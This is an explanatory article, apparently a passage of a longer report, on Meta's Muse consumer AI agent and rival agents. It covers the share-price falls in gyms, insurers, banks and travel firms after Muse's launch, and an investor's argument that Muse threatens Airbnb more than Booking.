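Meta can also promote Muse to the billions of people who already use its apps, while Instinct has relied on invitations and word of mouth. Payments are less of an obstacle for startups, since Link works with other agents too. Startups may have more trouble getting access to shops, because Walmart has more reason to negotiate with Meta than with a company that has 100,000 users.

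Instinct does seem to keep people once they trust it. Shinn says 80% of users stay after connecting their most important accounts. That figure isn't comparable to Muse's 23% retention after two weeks, because people who connect a bank card have already decided they like the product.

### Agents from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Apple

The startups also compete with other large companies. OpenAI introduced Dots, its always-on agents in ChatGPT, three weeks after Muse, and xAI had an agent called Grok Bot by 12 October, according to 投中网's *硅谷最火00后，讲透了AI助理的5个非共识观点* (2026). Google's Gemini Spark and Anthropic's Cowork both came out before Muse. The Rundown AI reported at the launch that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding more agent features to their existing apps, which could give people little reason to install a separate one. Dotson also counts an agentic version of Apple's Siri among Instinct's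 rivals. Unlike Meta or a startup, Apple can build an agent into the phone itself.

### Which shares fell

On 22 September, four days after Muse topped Apple's chart, investors sold shares in companies that might lose money if agents did people's comparing and canceling for them. The S&P 500's financial stocks fell nearly 2%, while the overall index barely moved. The table's figures for 22 September come from 智通财经's *Meta(META.US)Muse掀起“AI颠覆交易” 金融、保险、旅游股集体下挫* (2026). Those for the next day come from Moadel's *Travel Booking Stocks Tumble as Muse Threatens to Bypass Them* (2026) and show losses during trading, not at the close.

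| Company | Business | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| **22 September** | | |
| Planet Fitness | Gyms | 9.5% |
| Charles Schwab | Brokerage and banking | More than 6% |
| Allstate | Insurance | 5.5% |
| Orange, BT | Telecoms in France and Britain | About 4% each |
| JPMorgan Chase, Wells Fargo | Banking | More than 3% each |
| Booking Holdings | Online travel | 2.55% |
| **23 September** | | |
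| Expedia | Online travel | 7% |
| Airbnb | Home rentals | 6% |
| Booking Holdings | Online travel | 5% |

Muse could hurt gyms because they earn money from members who have stopped coming and never get around to canceling. If someone pays $25 a month and last went in April, an agent that reads their bank statements could point this out in September and offer to write the cancellation letter.

Goldman Sachs put together a group of stocks in companies that depend on this "consumer inertia". Its trading desk called Muse and Instinct a growing threat to businesses that rely on recurring bills, haggling and extra fees, especially telecoms, insurance and utilities. Rhys Williams, chief strategist at Wayve Capital Management, said Muse was undoubtedly bad for such companies. He considered agents mostly a novelty for now but expected them to be fairly common in two years.

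Insurers could lose revenue even if few customers left. For example, if an insurer charges loyal customers $1,200 a year and new ones $900, it may have to charge loyal customers less once AI agents start pointing out the difference.

On the other hand, price comparison websites have existed for decades, and many people still renew their insurance without comparing prices. An agent removes much of the work, but its user still has to install it, give it access to the bills and approve the switch. Sensor Tower estimated 2.5 million daily users in mid-October, less than 1% of the US population. Companies can also refuse to deal with agents, as JPMorgan and Amazon have done.

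The travel figures are uncertain too. Mandeep Singh and William Tong of Bloomberg Intelligence calculated that travel, ride-hailing and delivery companies could lose more than $5 billion in revenue if agents took 5% to 10% of their business. StockStory's *Expedia (EXPE) Stock Trades Down, Here Is Why* (2026) notes that this is a scenario, and that evidence for it would be travelers completing bookings inside an agent instead of on Expedia. Expedia's shares had also moved by more than 5% 21 times in the past year, so a 7% fall was less unusual than it sounds.

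### Whether Muse can replace Airbnb

The investor behind MBI Deep Dives thought Muse was a serious enough threat to Airbnb to sell a large holding in the company and buy more Meta shares. Muse had done much better in a test about ten days after its launch than in the investor's first Airbnb search, according to 华尔街见闻's *体验了Muse后，我清仓了Airbnb* (2026), a Chinese account of a podcast interview.

The investor asked Muse for five places within two hours' drive, based on past Airbnb stays. Muse looked through the booking history and the travel videos the investor had saved on Instagram, then suggested places with pictures and reasons. The investor liked a farmhouse and asked about booking it directly. Muse replied within a minute that this was possible and would cost 60% less than on Airbnb.

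That saving needs checking because Airbnb's fees are far below 60% of a booking, so avoiding them can't explain most of it. The host may have charged much less elsewhere, or Muse may have compared different dates or left out a cleaning fee. Muse had already shown the same investor an outdated price for a jacket.

Drew, the podcast's host, objected that Airbnb offers trust as well as listings. People hesitate to pay a stranger on the internet, and Airbnb can help with a refund if something goes wrong. Many Airbnb hosts also have no website where an agent could book. The investor replied that agents could judge a host by collecting reviews from across the web, and that hosts could tell their own agents to list a home on several sites and keep the calendars in sync.

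The second answer is stronger than the first. An agent could plausibly do the tedious work of keeping several calendars in sync, which would make Airbnb's selection less exclusive. But a guest can't get a refund from reviews when the farmhouse has no heating, so someone would still need to guarantee a direct booking.

Ehsan's *Airbnb Slides to $150* (2026) likewise argued that Airbnb's exposure depends on who owns the places to stay. Hotels are easier for an agent to book directly because most have their own websites. According to The Hotel Blueprint's *Expedia Stock Fall on Muse* (2026), the travel shares fell the day after a hotel deal for Muse, which suggests that investors were worried about agents booking hotels directly.

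The investor nevertheless thought Booking was safer than Airbnb. About 90% of Airbnb's traffic comes without paid advertising, which keeps its costs low, and it would lose that advantage if people started their searches in Muse. Booking already pays Google for about a third of its traffic. If travelers moved to agents, Booking might pay Meta or OpenAI instead, perhaps at a lower price.

Google has tried a version of this arrangement. The company added hotel booking to AI Mode, its conversational search, weeks before Muse came out, according to Travolution's *Meta launches Muse, a general‑purpose personal AI agent set to impact travel*. Expedia and Booking.com are among the partners, so an AI service can bring them customers. But Hilton and Marriott are partners too, and a traveler who books with them through Google doesn't need Expedia.
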